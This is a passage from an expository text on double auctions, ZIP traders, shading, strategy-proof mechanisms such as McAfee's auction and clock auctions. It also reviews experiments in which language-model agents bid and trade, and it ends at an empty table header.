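Even when prices converge in this sense, their average can be far from equilibrium. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that this can happen with random traders when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that one can predict the gap in advance. Cliff's lectures, *Market-Based Systems* (2008), outline the argument. Trades can occur only where the distribution of random bids overlaps the distribution of random asks. If the overlap is symmetric around the equilibrium price, high and low prices cancel out, so the average is near equilibrium. If it extends further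 on one side, the average shifts to that side.

Suppose, for example, that every buyer has a value of 100 and every seller a cost of 50. When a random bid and a random ask result in a trade, both lie between 50 and 100, with the bid at or above the ask. All such pairs are equally likely, so the average ask is about 67 and the average bid about 83. The price is whichever quote came first, and if that is the bid as often as the ask, the average price is 75.

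With four buyers and four sellers, any price from 50 to 100 is an equilibrium, and 75 is the midpoint. Adding a fifth seller lowers the equilibrium price to 50, because at any higher price five sellers want to sell and only four buyers want to buy. Random traders don't adjust their bids or asks for the extra seller. In a continuous double auction the lowest ask stays on display, which pulls prices down somewhat, but no seller asks less than 50 and nearly all ask more, so the average price must stay above equilibrium. The allocation is still fully efficient, because any four trades give the maximum surplus of 200.

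The market that Brewer and colleagues describe is also asymmetric, because the buyers' values fall in steps of 15 while the sellers' costs rise in steps of 5. In 1,000 simulated periods, random traders paid an average price of 67.0, which is above the equilibrium band, but the price of the last trade in each period averaged 52.6, which is below the band.

High efficiency and erratic prices can therefore go together. *Reducing Price Fluctuation in Continuous Double Auctions* (Niu, Cai and colleagues, 2006) reports 400 simulations of ten buyers and ten sellers trading over ten days. Random traders achieved 95.7 per cent efficiency with an α of 15.6, where α is Smith's measure of how far prices are from equilibrium. Traders that used recent quotes to estimate the chance of acceptance at each price achieved 99.2 per cent with an α of 4.2. When the exchange instead priced each trade at the average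 of the last four matched pairs of quotes, the random traders' α fell to 12.2. Their efficiency didn't change, because the new rule changed the prices they paid but not who traded.

### A trader that adjusts its margin

Cliff and Bruten wanted to know how little a trader has to learn for prices to settle. Their answer was the "zero-intelligence-plus" (ZIP) trader, which keeps a profit margin and adjusts it after each quote in the market, using a rule that Cliff sets out.

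A ZIP trader whose value or cost is λ quotes the price p = λ(1 + μ), where μ is its margin. A seller's margin is zero or more, and a buyer's is between −1 and 0. A seller with cost 30 and a margin of 1 therefore asks 60. When someone quotes a price q, the other traders compare it with their own prices:

| What happens to the quote q | Sellers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accepts it | Those asking q or less raise their asks | Those bidding q or more lower their bids |
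| It was a bid, and a seller accepts it | Those still in the market and asking q or more also lower their asks | No further change |
| It was an ask, and a buyer accepts it | No further change | Those still in the market and bidding q or less also raise their bids |
| It was an ask, and nobody accepts it | Those still in the market and asking q or more lower their asks | No change |
| It was a bid, and nobody accepts it | No change | Those still in the market and bidding q or less raise their bids |

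In other words, a trader tries for more profit when it sees that it could have had a better price, and settles for less when it is in danger of being left out. Having chosen a direction, it works out the size of the change:

1. It sets a target price τ = A + R × q, where A and R are small random adjustments to the quote, one added and one multiplied.
2. It moves part of the way towards the target. The intended change is Δ = β(τ − p), where β is its learning rate.
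3. It smooths this change with earlier ones. The smoothed change Γ is γ times the previous Γ plus (1 − γ) times Δ. It starts at zero, and a higher γ makes the trader slower to change direction.
4. It adds Γ to its price and recalculates its margin as μ = (p + Γ)/λ − 1.

Suppose the seller with cost 30 is asking 60 when it sees a trade at 70. Its target is 71, its learning rate is 0.3 and γ is one half. The intended change is 0.3 × 11 = 3.3, and smoothing halves it to 1.65, so the seller now asks 61.65. After another trade at 70 with the same target, the smoothed change is 2.23 and the seller asks 63.88.

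This is enough to deal with the fifth seller. If it hasn't traded, it keeps lowering its ask when it sees others sell for less or fail to sell, and it stops only when its margin reaches zero, at a price of 50. Cliff and Bruten found that ZIP traders matched human data significantly more closely than random traders did. The rule is still very simple, with eight parameters governing a trader's behaviour (Cliff, 2006, *ZIP60*).

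However, ZIP doesn't resolve Gjerstad and Shachat's objection about the constraint. A seller's margin can't be negative and a buyer's can't be positive, so the no-loss constraint is built into the trader. The trader must therefore know its limit price, λ, before it can act. ZIP shows how little learning is needed for stable prices among traders that already know what the good is worth to them.

### Markets that never run down

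If the range of random traders' prices narrows only because the best opportunities run out, it shouldn't narrow when new opportunities keep arriving. Brewer and colleagues (2002) built a market to test this.

In each experiment, sixteen Caltech undergraduates traded continuously for two to three hours. Instead of the usual values and costs, they received private offers from the experimenter. When a participant used an offer, or left it for two minutes, the computer passed it to the next person on the same side of the market. Trades therefore didn't change supply or demand. The participants didn't know this, and the experimenters didn't tell them when they changed the offers. For comparison, Brewer and colleagues ran random traders through well over a million trades under the same conditions.

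In the following results the equilibrium price is between 55 and 60:

| Traders and market | Average price | Variance of prices |
|---|---|---|
| Students, replenished market, first 100 trades | 81.2 | 85.5 |
| Students, replenished market, last 93 trades | 63.4 | 6.5 |
| Random traders, replenished market | 78.3 | 675 |
| Random traders, ordinary market, all trades | 67.0 | 531 |
| Random traders, ordinary market, last trade of each period | 52.6 | 152 |

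The students' prices settled, while the random traders' prices never did. When the experimenters raised the equilibrium to between 180 and 185, the students' prices rose to an average of about 165 within a few dozen trades. So humans do something that stabilizes prices even when the market isn't shrinking, although this experiment doesn't identify what.

The students didn't quite reach the textbook equilibrium, though. In another session with the same band of 55 to 60 but steeper demand, their prices settled around 76. Brewer and colleagues got a better fit by counting how often each private offer had come round. Buyers with high values use their offers quickly, so those offers circulate faster and make up more of the demand than a snapshot suggests. This adjustment also roughly predicted the random traders' average price in the replenished market, 80 against an actual 78.3, which Brewer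 and colleagues found puzzling. The adjustment can only be calculated after trading ends, so it is less useful as a forecast.

There is very strong evidence that prices converge when people trade in ordinary double auctions. Caltech's *Famous Economics Experiment Reproduced Thousands of Times* describes an analysis of 2,000 repetitions by researchers around the world. But a busy computing cluster, where new jobs arrive as old ones finish, is probably more like the replenished market than Smith's classroom. If its agents don't learn, we have little reason to expect the price of an hour of computing time to settle during the evening.

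### When traders can't redraw their quotes

Gode and Sunder's exchange cancelled every outstanding quote after each trade, so all the remaining traders could draw new prices. Even the efficiency result depends on this rule, which they presented as a simplification. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2011) tests what happens without it.

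They simulated markets of 40, 200 and 1,000 traders who wanted to buy or sell one unit each. Values and costs were random numbers between 0 and 1, and every trader obeyed the no-loss constraint. The traders queued up to quote, and the session ended when the queue was empty. In one version, each trade cancelled the open quotes and sent their owners back to the queue. In the other, quotes stood until someone accepted them or the session ended, so each trader could quote only once. With 200 traders, the averages over 500 runs were:

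| | New quotes after each trade | One quote per trader |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 91.0% | 49.7% |
| Surplus lost because profitable trades didn't happen | 5.5% | 49.5% |
| Surplus lost because extramarginal traders took part | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The best of the 500 runs with single quotes realised 68.4 per cent of the available surplus, less than the 75.9 per cent realised in the worst run with new quotes. Adding traders didn't help much, and single quotes still realised only 51.7 per cent with 1,000 traders. A buyer who draws a very low bid has no chance to correct it, and about half of the available surplus is lost this way.

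Standing quotes did keep out more extramarginal traders, because a good bid that stays on display is hard for a low-value buyer to beat. LiCalzi and colleagues therefore tried cancelling the open quotes after only some trades. With 200 traders, a 70 per cent chance of cancellation after each trade was enough for average efficiency above 90 per cent. With 1,000 traders, a 20 per cent chance gave at least 93 per cent.

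These results weaken the claim that individual rationality is sufficient, since every trader in both versions was individually rational. They also suggest that the cluster's operator could let orders expire from time to time so that agents have to quote again, though this would not help an agent that submits the same bid every time.

### The claim that remains

The 1993 result still holds for surplus in simple markets. If each trader has a fixed private value or cost, refuses to trade at a loss and gets many chances to quote, a double auction will usually realise most of the available surplus, even when the quotes are otherwise random. The result doesn't imply that prices will be stable or close to equilibrium, so an operator who wants to use the price of an hour of processor time to decide whether to buy more processors needs traders that learn.

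The result also doesn't cover traders that may accept losses, knowingly or by mistake. The exchange has no way to distinguish a buyer who pays 77.50 for an hour worth 50 from one who urgently needs it, so it will give the hour to either.

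## Auction rules that make honest bidding safe

Clever traders can lower a market's efficiency too. In the cluster's call market, for example, the buyer with value 70 can get a lower price by bidding 66. Economists call it *shading* when a trader bids below its value, or asks above its cost, to get a better price. If the trade still goes through, shading only moves money between buyers and sellers. But the buyer can't see the ask it has to meet, so it may shade too far and lose a profitable trade.

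Shading bids never breaks the no-loss constraint. Random traders can't shade on purpose, but an agent instructed to maximise its principal's profit may well do so.

### Shading with one buyer and one seller

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a market in which one buyer and one seller make sealed offers. Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and each trader knows only its own. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

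Suppose also that the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4, so that its asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid b slightly, it wins a few more trades, each worth v − b to it. It also pays half of the increase on every trade it would have won anyway, and the chance of those is proportional to b − 1/4. The best bid balances the two effects:

v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12

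By the same calculation, the seller's best ask against this buyer is again 2c/3 + 1/4. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to the other, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*.

With these strategies, the bid reaches the ask only if v − c is at least 1/4. A buyer with value 0.9 bids 0.68 and a seller with cost 0.7 asks 0.72, so they don't trade, although both could have gained. To find the total loss, let d stand for v − c. Positive values of d have density 1 − d, so honest traders would realise an expected surplus of

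∫ d(1 − d) dd from 0 to 1 = 1/6

Starting the integral at 1/4 instead gives 9/64, or 84 per cent of the maximum. The traders miss 44 per cent of the profitable trades, but these are the least valuable ones.

Constrained random traders do much worse if they quote only once. With asks of up to 1, the formula for the chance that two random quotes meet implies that they realise about 23 per cent of the surplus. If they can keep quoting, they eventually make every profitable trade and realise all of it. Clever traders might benefit less from extra rounds, because expecting another round gives them a reason to hold out in this one.

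### Why no pricing rule solves the problem

A different pricing rule might seem to be the answer. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rule for trade between one buyer and one seller can have all four of these properties:

1. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that each trader does best by being honest if the other is.
2. Neither trader expects to lose by taking part.
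3. Nobody outside the trade has to subsidise it.
4. The good changes hands exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

The theorem assumes that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, that each trader knows only its own, and that both care only about their expected gain. It also assumes that every number within each trader's range is possible, and that the two ranges overlap. If the value were always above 60 and the cost always below 50, both traders would always gain by trading at a fixed price of 55.

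The theorem covers haggling and other long negotiations as well as sealed offers, so a better negotiation protocol can't avoid the result. A mediator could reproduce the equilibrium outcome of any negotiation by asking both traders what the item is worth to them and then playing their strategies for them.

The uniform example shows why the four properties conflict. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value v trades whenever the cost is below v, which has probability v. A buyer with value 0.61 could pretend that its value is 0.60. It would then trade as often as a buyer at 0.60 and at the same price, but gain 0.01 more from each trade. To keep it honest, the rule has to give it an average gain at least 0.006 (0.60 × 0.01) higher than that of the buyer at 0.60.

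These steps add up to an expected gain of at least v²/2 for a buyer with value v, which averages to at least 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, sellers must also expect to gain at least 1/6 on average. Together they need at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so someone else would have to pay the difference.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that in the uniform case no rule with the first three properties does better than 9/64, so splitting the difference between sealed offers is as good as any other such rule.

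Two agents that reported their true values would realise the full 1/6. But each principal could then do better by telling its agent to shade its bid. The inefficiency comes from what the principals want and know, so more capable agents wouldn't remove it.

### How more traders reduce shading

Competition reduces shading. In a larger market, a buyer who bids below its true value is more likely to lose the trade to another buyer and less likely to affect the price. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) showed in *The rate of convergence to efficiency in the buyer's bid double auction* that, with m traders on each side of the market, the gap between a trader's bid and its true value is O(1/m), meaning at most some constant divided by m.

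Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, studied markets where the price equates reported demand and supply. They found that in any equilibrium misreporting is O(1/m) and inefficiency is O(1/m²), so doubling the number of traders, m, halves the limit on misreporting and quarters the limit on inefficiency.

A rough calculation shows why the share of surplus lost falls with the square of market size. With m buyers and m sellers, neighbouring values are about 1/m apart. If traders shade their bids and asks by a similar amount, they lose only a few trades near the equilibrium price, each worth about 1/m. Total surplus grows in proportion to m, so the share lost is about 1/m².

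A price fixed in advance is much less efficient. Even if it is right on average, the numbers of buyers and sellers willing to trade at that price will usually differ by roughly √m, and the surplus buyers or sellers cannot trade. The working-paper version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* gives an inefficiency of O(1/√m) for this rule.

The fast convergence depends on the traders reasoning well. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each trader knows how likely the others are to have each value or cost, correctly anticipates how they turn these into bids and asks, and chooses its own best reply. Traders shade less in a large market because they understand that shading is riskier there. An agent with a fixed habit of shading doesn't make this adjustment.

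Suppose a very large market has equal numbers of buyers and sellers, with values and costs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The sellers are honest, but every buyer bids two thirds of its value. The price settles at 0.4 instead of 0.5, and efficiency stays at 96 per cent even if more traders join. The loss is small because all buyers lower their bids by the same proportion, so the buyers with the highest values still trade.

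If half of the buyers are honest and the other half bid half their value, the price is again 0.4 and the number of trades is the same. But honest buyers now trade if their value is above 0.4, while the others trade only if theirs is above 0.8, so efficiency falls to 88 per cent. Uneven shading is therefore more harmful than uniform shading, and an operator who admits many kinds of agents should expect shading to be uneven.

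### A double auction in which shading doesn't pay

An operator can avoid relying on equilibrium reasoning by choosing *strategy-proof* rules, under which reporting one's true value is best whatever the others do. The standard example for a single item is the *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. It therefore gains nothing by misreporting its value, since a lower bid could lose it a profitable purchase and a higher one could make it pay more than the item is worth to it.

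Applying the same idea directly to both sides of a market makes the exchange lose money. In the cluster, each successful buyer would pay 65, the lowest bid that would still have let it trade, and each successful seller would receive 70, the highest ask that would still have let it trade. All three efficient trades would go through, but the exchange would lose 5 on each.

Preston McAfee found a way round this in 1992 by giving up the least valuable trade when necessary. His auction works as follows:

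1. The exchange ranks and matches bids and asks as in an ordinary call market.
2. It averages the highest bid and the lowest ask among the traders left unmatched. This is the trial price.
3. If the trial price is no higher than the last matched bid and no lower than the last matched ask, every matched pair trades at that price.
4. Otherwise the last matched pair doesn't trade. The remaining buyers pay the dropped buyer's bid, and the remaining sellers receive the dropped seller's ask.

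In the cluster, the unmatched traders are the buyer at 50 and the seller at 85, so the trial price is (50 + 85)/2 = 67.50. This lies between 65 and 70, so all three pairs trade. If the lowest buyer's value were 20 instead of 50, the trial price would be 52.50, which the seller at 65 couldn't accept, and the exchange would drop the third pair. The buyers at 100 and 90 would pay 70 each, and the sellers at 30 and 45 would receive 65 each. The surplus would be 115 out of a possible 120, with 105 going to the traders and 10 to the exchange.

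The buyer at 70 can no longer gain by bidding 66. The trial price of 67.50 depends only on traders who stay out, so a bid of 66 would only make the buyer lose a profitable trade. When the exchange drops a pair, the traders who set the prices don't trade at those prices, so they have nothing to gain by changing their reports either.

McAfee's auction loses at most the least valuable efficient trade, but in a market with only one such trade this can be the whole surplus. With many traders, the money the exchange keeps may matter more than the lost trade. The working paper that compares pricing rules gives an inefficiency of O(1/m) for a "dual price mechanism", worse than the O(1/m²) for an ordinary double auction with strategic traders. So when there are many sophisticated traders, McAfee's rule may leave them with less than an ordinary double auction would. Its advantage is that a trader needs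 to know only its own value or cost.

The exchange's operator may be tempted to cheat. In the original example the exchange earns nothing, but if the operator secretly discarded the bid of 50, the trial price would fall too low for the third trade to happen, and the exchange would keep 10. The operator would need to publish the bids afterwards or give the money away in a way that doesn't depend on the bids.

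The protection also covers only traders who want a single unit. Suppose the buyers at 100 and 50 are the same agent, which wants two hours and values the second less. If it lowers its second bid from 50 to 46, the trial price falls to 65.50 and the agent saves 2 on its first hour. Agents that want only one unit can find similar opportunities by coordinating false reports or bidding under several identities.

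### Rules whose safety is easier to see

A trader benefits from strategy-proof rules only if it bids honestly, and people often don't, even when honesty is best. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, gives an example of why the best bid can be hard to recognize. In the example, you value an item at $3.50 in a sealed second-price auction. Bids are in whole dollars from $0 to $7, and nobody wins if the highest bid is tied. The best bid is $4. To see that it is better than $7, you have to notice that the two bids give different results only if the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6, and that a $7 bid then wins at a price above $3.50.

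In 2017 Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, *obvious strategy-proofness*, which requires that at every point where a trader could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of continuing honestly is at least as good as the best result of departing. The sealed second-price auction fails this test. A trader who values the item at $4 might get nothing by bidding $4, but might get the item for free by bidding $7.

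An ascending clock auction makes honest bidding safe. The price rises in small steps, and each bidder says whether to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last bidder left. A bidder that values the item at 70 and sees a price of 60 can stay and plan to leave at 70. At worst it gains nothing, which is all it would get by leaving now. Once the price reaches 71, winning would mean a loss of at least 1, so the bidder can't gain by staying. It doesn't have to think about what the others might do, which makes the format attractive for agents of limited or unknown reasoning ability.

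A double auction can use clocks as well. The exchange starts with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, a low price for buyers and a high price for sellers. It moves the two prices towards each other at the same speed. When a trader leaves, the price on that side stops until someone on the other side leaves too. The auction ends once the numbers of buyers and sellers are equal and the buyers' price is at least as high as the sellers' price.

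In the cluster, the buyer at 50 and the seller at 85 leave first. The prices then move from 50 and 85 until they meet at 67.50, where three pairs trade. If the lowest buyer's value is 20 instead of 50, the prices resume from 20 and 85 after the first two departures. The seller at 65 leaves when the buyers' price is 40, and the buyers' price then rises alone until the buyer at 70 leaves. Two pairs trade, with buyers paying 70 and sellers receiving 65. The results match those of McAfee's auction, but each trader only has to compare the current price with its own value or cost.

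Obviousness may not be the main reason clock auctions help people. Zhang cites a 2022 experiment by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in which some people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock carry it out. This format isn't obviously strategy-proof, yet it removed about half of the extra errors found in ordinary sealed bidding. Letting people decide at each price removed a further 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and showing when rivals left accounted for nearly 40 per cent.

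Zhang's explanation is that a clock draws attention to the comparison between neighbouring bids, since the bidder must choose whether to leave now or go one step further. He also points out that Li's standard can classify a difficult game as simple. If White has a winning strategy in chess, chess is obviously strategy-proof for White because following that strategy guarantees a win, even though the strategy is difficult to find. In a clock auction, the right plan is easy to find if the bidder knows its own value.

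### Language models in sealed-bid and clock auctions

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether clock auctions also help language models. Three copies of a model competed for one item. Each copy had its own value for the item and was told to maximise expected profit. The auctions were separate, and the copies received no feedback from earlier ones. Shah and colleagues measured the average distance between a bid and the theoretically best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid.

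In the comparison below, each value was the sum of a common component between 0 and 29 and a private component between 0 and 20. Honest bidding was best in all three formats.

| Bidders | Sealed second-price bids | Clock, rivals' exits visible | Clock, rivals' exits hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.6% | 5.7% | Too few bids |
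| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | Too few bids | 1.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.4% | No bids | No bids |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.1% | Too few bids | Too few bids |

The figures for people were reconstructed from published summary statistics, so small differences between people and models mean little. Claude's and Gemini's results in the clock auction are based on only 46 bids each. Still, the clock auction reduced errors wherever there were enough bids to judge.

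The gaps in the table matter to anyone running such an auction. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, stated the best strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure. A clock auction requires an agent to answer in the right format at every price, and an agent that understands the auction perfectly can still fail at this. An operator could accept a sealed price limit from such an agent and have a program answer the clock for it.

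The models also made different errors from people, who mostly bid too high in second-price auctions with independent values. Among bids that missed the true value by more than 2 per cent, 81 per cent of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low, while about two thirds of Claude's were too high. Only the high bids can break the no-loss constraint, by winning an item for more than it is worth to the bidder.

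*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) studies where the low bids come from. It tests GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, older models that still make enough mistakes to study. Three bidders again competed for one item, with independent values between $0 and $49. Switching from sealed bids to a clock auction with hidden exits moved Gemma's average bid from $5.30 below its value to $0.30 below, and GPT-4o's from $3.30 below to $0.50 below. Gemini improved less, from $1.60 below to $1.20 below.

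Before each sealed bid, the models wrote a short plan, most often to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, but not in a second-price auction. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66 per cent of its plans for first-price auctions and 68 per cent of those for second-price auctions. It seems to have hardly adjusted its strategy to the payment rule.

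Zhu and colleagues also tried adding text to the instructions while keeping sealed bids. The table shows the average absolute error across the four models.

| Added text | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens if you win or lose, and says that the bid doesn't set the price | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Says that the bid determines whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
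| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the model to be averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Stating the relevant fact helped, but asking for more reasoning didn't. The prompt about worst cases, which is the closest to Li's theory, raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2 to 43 per cent but barely changed the bids. The two improvements at the top of the table are statistically significant as planned comparisons, but they narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent threshold after correction for all twenty texts that Zhu and colleagues tried.

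Newer models largely avoid the basic problem. With the ordinary instructions, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of $0.03. But when the instructions described the same rule differently, calling the highest rival bid the "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24. In many of its plans, Claude mistook the rule for a first-price auction and correctly derived the best strategy for that. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. An operator should therefore test the exact wording of its rules on the agents it expects, even if those agents can prove that honest bidding is best.

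These experiments measure bids, and a bidding error doesn't always reduce surplus. If all three bidders bid below their values by the same percentage, the one who values the item most still wins, at a lower price. In both experiments, only one side of the market bid, and for a single item, so they don't show how language models behave when buyers and sellers both make offers.

### Mistakes that strategy-proof rules don't correct

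McAfee's auction removes the reason to shade bids, but an agent that shades out of habit can reduce the surplus more than it would in an ordinary call market. If the buyer whose value is 70 bids 66, the call market still makes all three trades and realises a surplus of 120. In McAfee's auction, the trial price of 67.50 is now above the third bid, so the third pair doesn't trade and the surplus is 115.

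It doesn't prevent overbidding either. If the buyer at 50 bids 95, as in the earlier example of a spending cap, the unmatched traders are the buyer at 70 and the seller at 85. The trial price is then 77.50, and the result, including the confused buyer's loss, is the same as in the ordinary call market.

Whether a clock would help depends on the cause of the mistake. If the agent knows the hour is worth 50 but misunderstands the payment rule, it may well drop out at 50 when asked repeatedly whether to stay or leave. If it believes the hour is worth 95, it will follow the honest strategy correctly and stay in until the auction ends at 77.50. The same happens if the agent wants the hour for a purpose its principal doesn't share. Strategy-proof rules give an agent a reason to report the value it acts on, but they don't correct errors in that value.

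## How language-model agents trade in experiments

In the sealed-bid and clock experiments, language models only bought. In a double auction they also sell, and a trade depends on both a buyer's quote and a seller's quote, each chosen for that side's profit. Several experiments from 2026 put models on both sides of a market. Average efficiency in these experiments ranges from about a third to 100 per cent, and changing the trading rules can move the same model from one end of that range to the other.

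### A repeat of Smith's classroom market

Struski and colleagues reran Smith's first test with copies of one language model in place of the students. Eleven buyers had values from $0.75 to $3.25, and eleven sellers had costs over the same range. Theory again predicts six trades at $2.00, and the largest possible surplus is $7.50. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro separately, with ten runs of five rounds for each.

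Each turn, a program randomly picked one agent that hadn't yet traded that round and asked it for a price. The agent saw its own value or cost, the standing bid and ask, and the history of quotes and trades. It was instructed to maximise profit and never trade at a loss. The exchange would have accepted a losing quote, so avoiding losses depended on the model following its instructions. A round lasted at most 300 turns.

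| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Efficiency, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 70% | 66% | 58% | 72% |
| Efficiency, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 59% | 56% | 36% | 67% |
| α, GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| α, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| α, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
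| α, Smith's students | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

α is again Smith's measure of how far prices are from equilibrium. Only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily, as the students had, but its prices in the last round were still about as scattered as the students' were in the first. The two larger models did not steadily become more efficient, although every agent could read what had happened in earlier rounds. The students realised the whole surplus in their fifth period, according to the calculation from Smith's records.

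Surprisingly, the smallest model did best, but Struski and colleagues warn that they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of size. They mention a 2025 study of simulated investors in which larger models also traded less like people. In Chupilkin's experiments, however, GPT-5 was more efficient than GPT-5 mini under all five trading rules he tried.

Jia and Yuan (2024) attempted the same test earlier with GPT-4 in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, and concluded that language models lack the capacity to reach equilibrium. They report a single series of five rounds, in which α was 4.2, 20.0, 11.3, 11.8 and 2.7. The last figure is lower than the students' 3.5, so the series is weak evidence that the model couldn't reach equilibrium, though it doesn't show steady learning either.

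The number of trades is more informative. GPT-4 made six trades in every round but one, when it made five. GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, averaged three. But the rules differed. Jia and Yuan set no fixed number of turns and closed a round only after three final calls produced no new prices.

### One-cent improvements and the turn limit

Most of the time, the agents in the 2026 experiment improved on the standing quote by one cent, the smallest possible step. An agent that does this moves to the front of the queue and gives up almost no profit, but any rival can take that place by improving the quote by another cent. If the standing bid is $1.00 and the standing ask is $3.00, they meet only after 200 such steps.

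The most important factor was how soon an agent stopped haggling and accepted the other side's quote. GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed, while Gemini accepted when the gap was still about $0.50 on average. GPT-5.4 mini behaved differently as a seller than as a buyer. Over 90 per cent of its sellers' price improvements were single cents, but nearly 40 per cent of its buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents, and its buyers accepted asks when the gap was still about 25 cents. These impatient buyers probably kept trades happening in its market.

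Gemini was the only model whose reasoning Struski and colleagues could read. Its reasoning contained more about strategy and maximising before one-cent steps, and more about urgency and securing the trade before it accepted a quote. They treat this as suggestive, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its decision.

When one side had made the first offer of a run, GPT-5.4 agents on the other side nearly always opened at exactly their own value or cost. A buyer that does this reveals its private value and makes no profit if a seller accepts the bid. A profit-maximising buyer could have opened lower and raised its bid later, so "greedy" doesn't quite describe GPT-5.4.

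Waiting can also reduce the agent's own expected gain. Suppose the buyer with value $3.25 sees an ask of $2.50. Buying now gains it $0.75. Holding out for $2.00 would gain it $1.25, so waiting is better only if the chance of getting that price is above 60 per cent. In GPT-5.4's markets, only about half of the efficient number of trades took place, so on average a buyer in this position would have done better to accept.

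The limit of 300 turns makes these results harder to interpret. Six trades in 300 turns leaves 50 turns per trade, and some of those turns go to agents whose value or cost doesn't let them improve on the standing quote. GPT-5.4 was still haggling when the turns ran out. Struski and colleagues accept that more turns might have produced more trades, but argue that slowness is itself a defect because a market is inefficient until it converges. This is a fair point about goods that lose value while agents haggle, such as an hour of processor time tonight.

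But the agents didn't know the deadline, so they couldn't weigh the risk of missing it. The instructions mentioned a cap on orders without giving its size or the number of turns left, and an agent could at best guess the deadline from the record of earlier rounds. Smith's students, by contrast, knew that a trading period would last only a few minutes.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed too. On each turn, the buyer was asked whether it wanted to announce a bid, which had to be higher than the standing bid. There was no separate option to accept an ask, so the buyer had to enter a bid at or above the ask to accept it. This was in the general rules, but a question about beating the standing bid may well encourage an agent to beat it by a cent.

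The turn limit reduced the surplus by more than it would have if the most valuable trades had been made first. When the buyer with the highest value is paired with the seller with the lowest cost, and so on down the list, the six efficient trades are worth $2.50, $2.00, $1.50, $1.00, $0.50 and $0, so the best three would realise 80 per cent of the surplus. GPT-5.4 averaged three trades per round but realised only 53 per cent. This is close to the 50 per cent expected if the traders were picked at random from the six buyers and six sellers who can trade at $2.00 without a loss. Gemini averaged 4.3 trades and realised 70 per cent, compared with the 71 per cent expected from random selection.

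The most valuable trades didn't happen first. This would hardly matter in a market that runs until everyone who can profit has traded, because all six trades would eventually take place. When the market closes early, it loses about a sixth of the surplus on average for each missing trade, rather than the small amount that the least valuable trade is worth.

Extra time would have helped GPT-5.4 mini much less, because its problem was trades by extramarginal buyers and sellers. It averaged 6.2 trades in the last round and still lost 9 per cent of the surplus, although five trades between the right traders would have realised all of it.

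An operator could give agents more turns and tell them how many remain. It could also require every new quote to improve on the old one by at least ten cents, which would close a $2.00 gap within 20 steps. The experiment tested neither change, so their effect on these models is uncertain.

### The same agents under five trading rules

Chupilkin kept the agents and their values fixed and changed only the rules. The numbers for the computing cluster come from his market, where buyers had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50 and sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The agents were copies of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model traded in ten separate markets of five periods under each rule. He instructed the agents not to bid above their values or ask below their costs.

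The five rules were:

- *Call market.* Everyone submits a sealed quote, and the exchange matches them.
- *Continuous double auction.* Agents arrive in random order, once each per period. On arrival, an agent can accept the best standing offer, post one offer of its own, or pass.
- *Posted offers.* Each seller posts a price, and each buyer picks one seller or passes.
- *Posted bids.* Each buyer posts a price, and each seller picks one buyer or passes.
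- *Bilateral bargaining.* The experimenter pairs buyers and sellers at random. Both name a price once, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

| | All four models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
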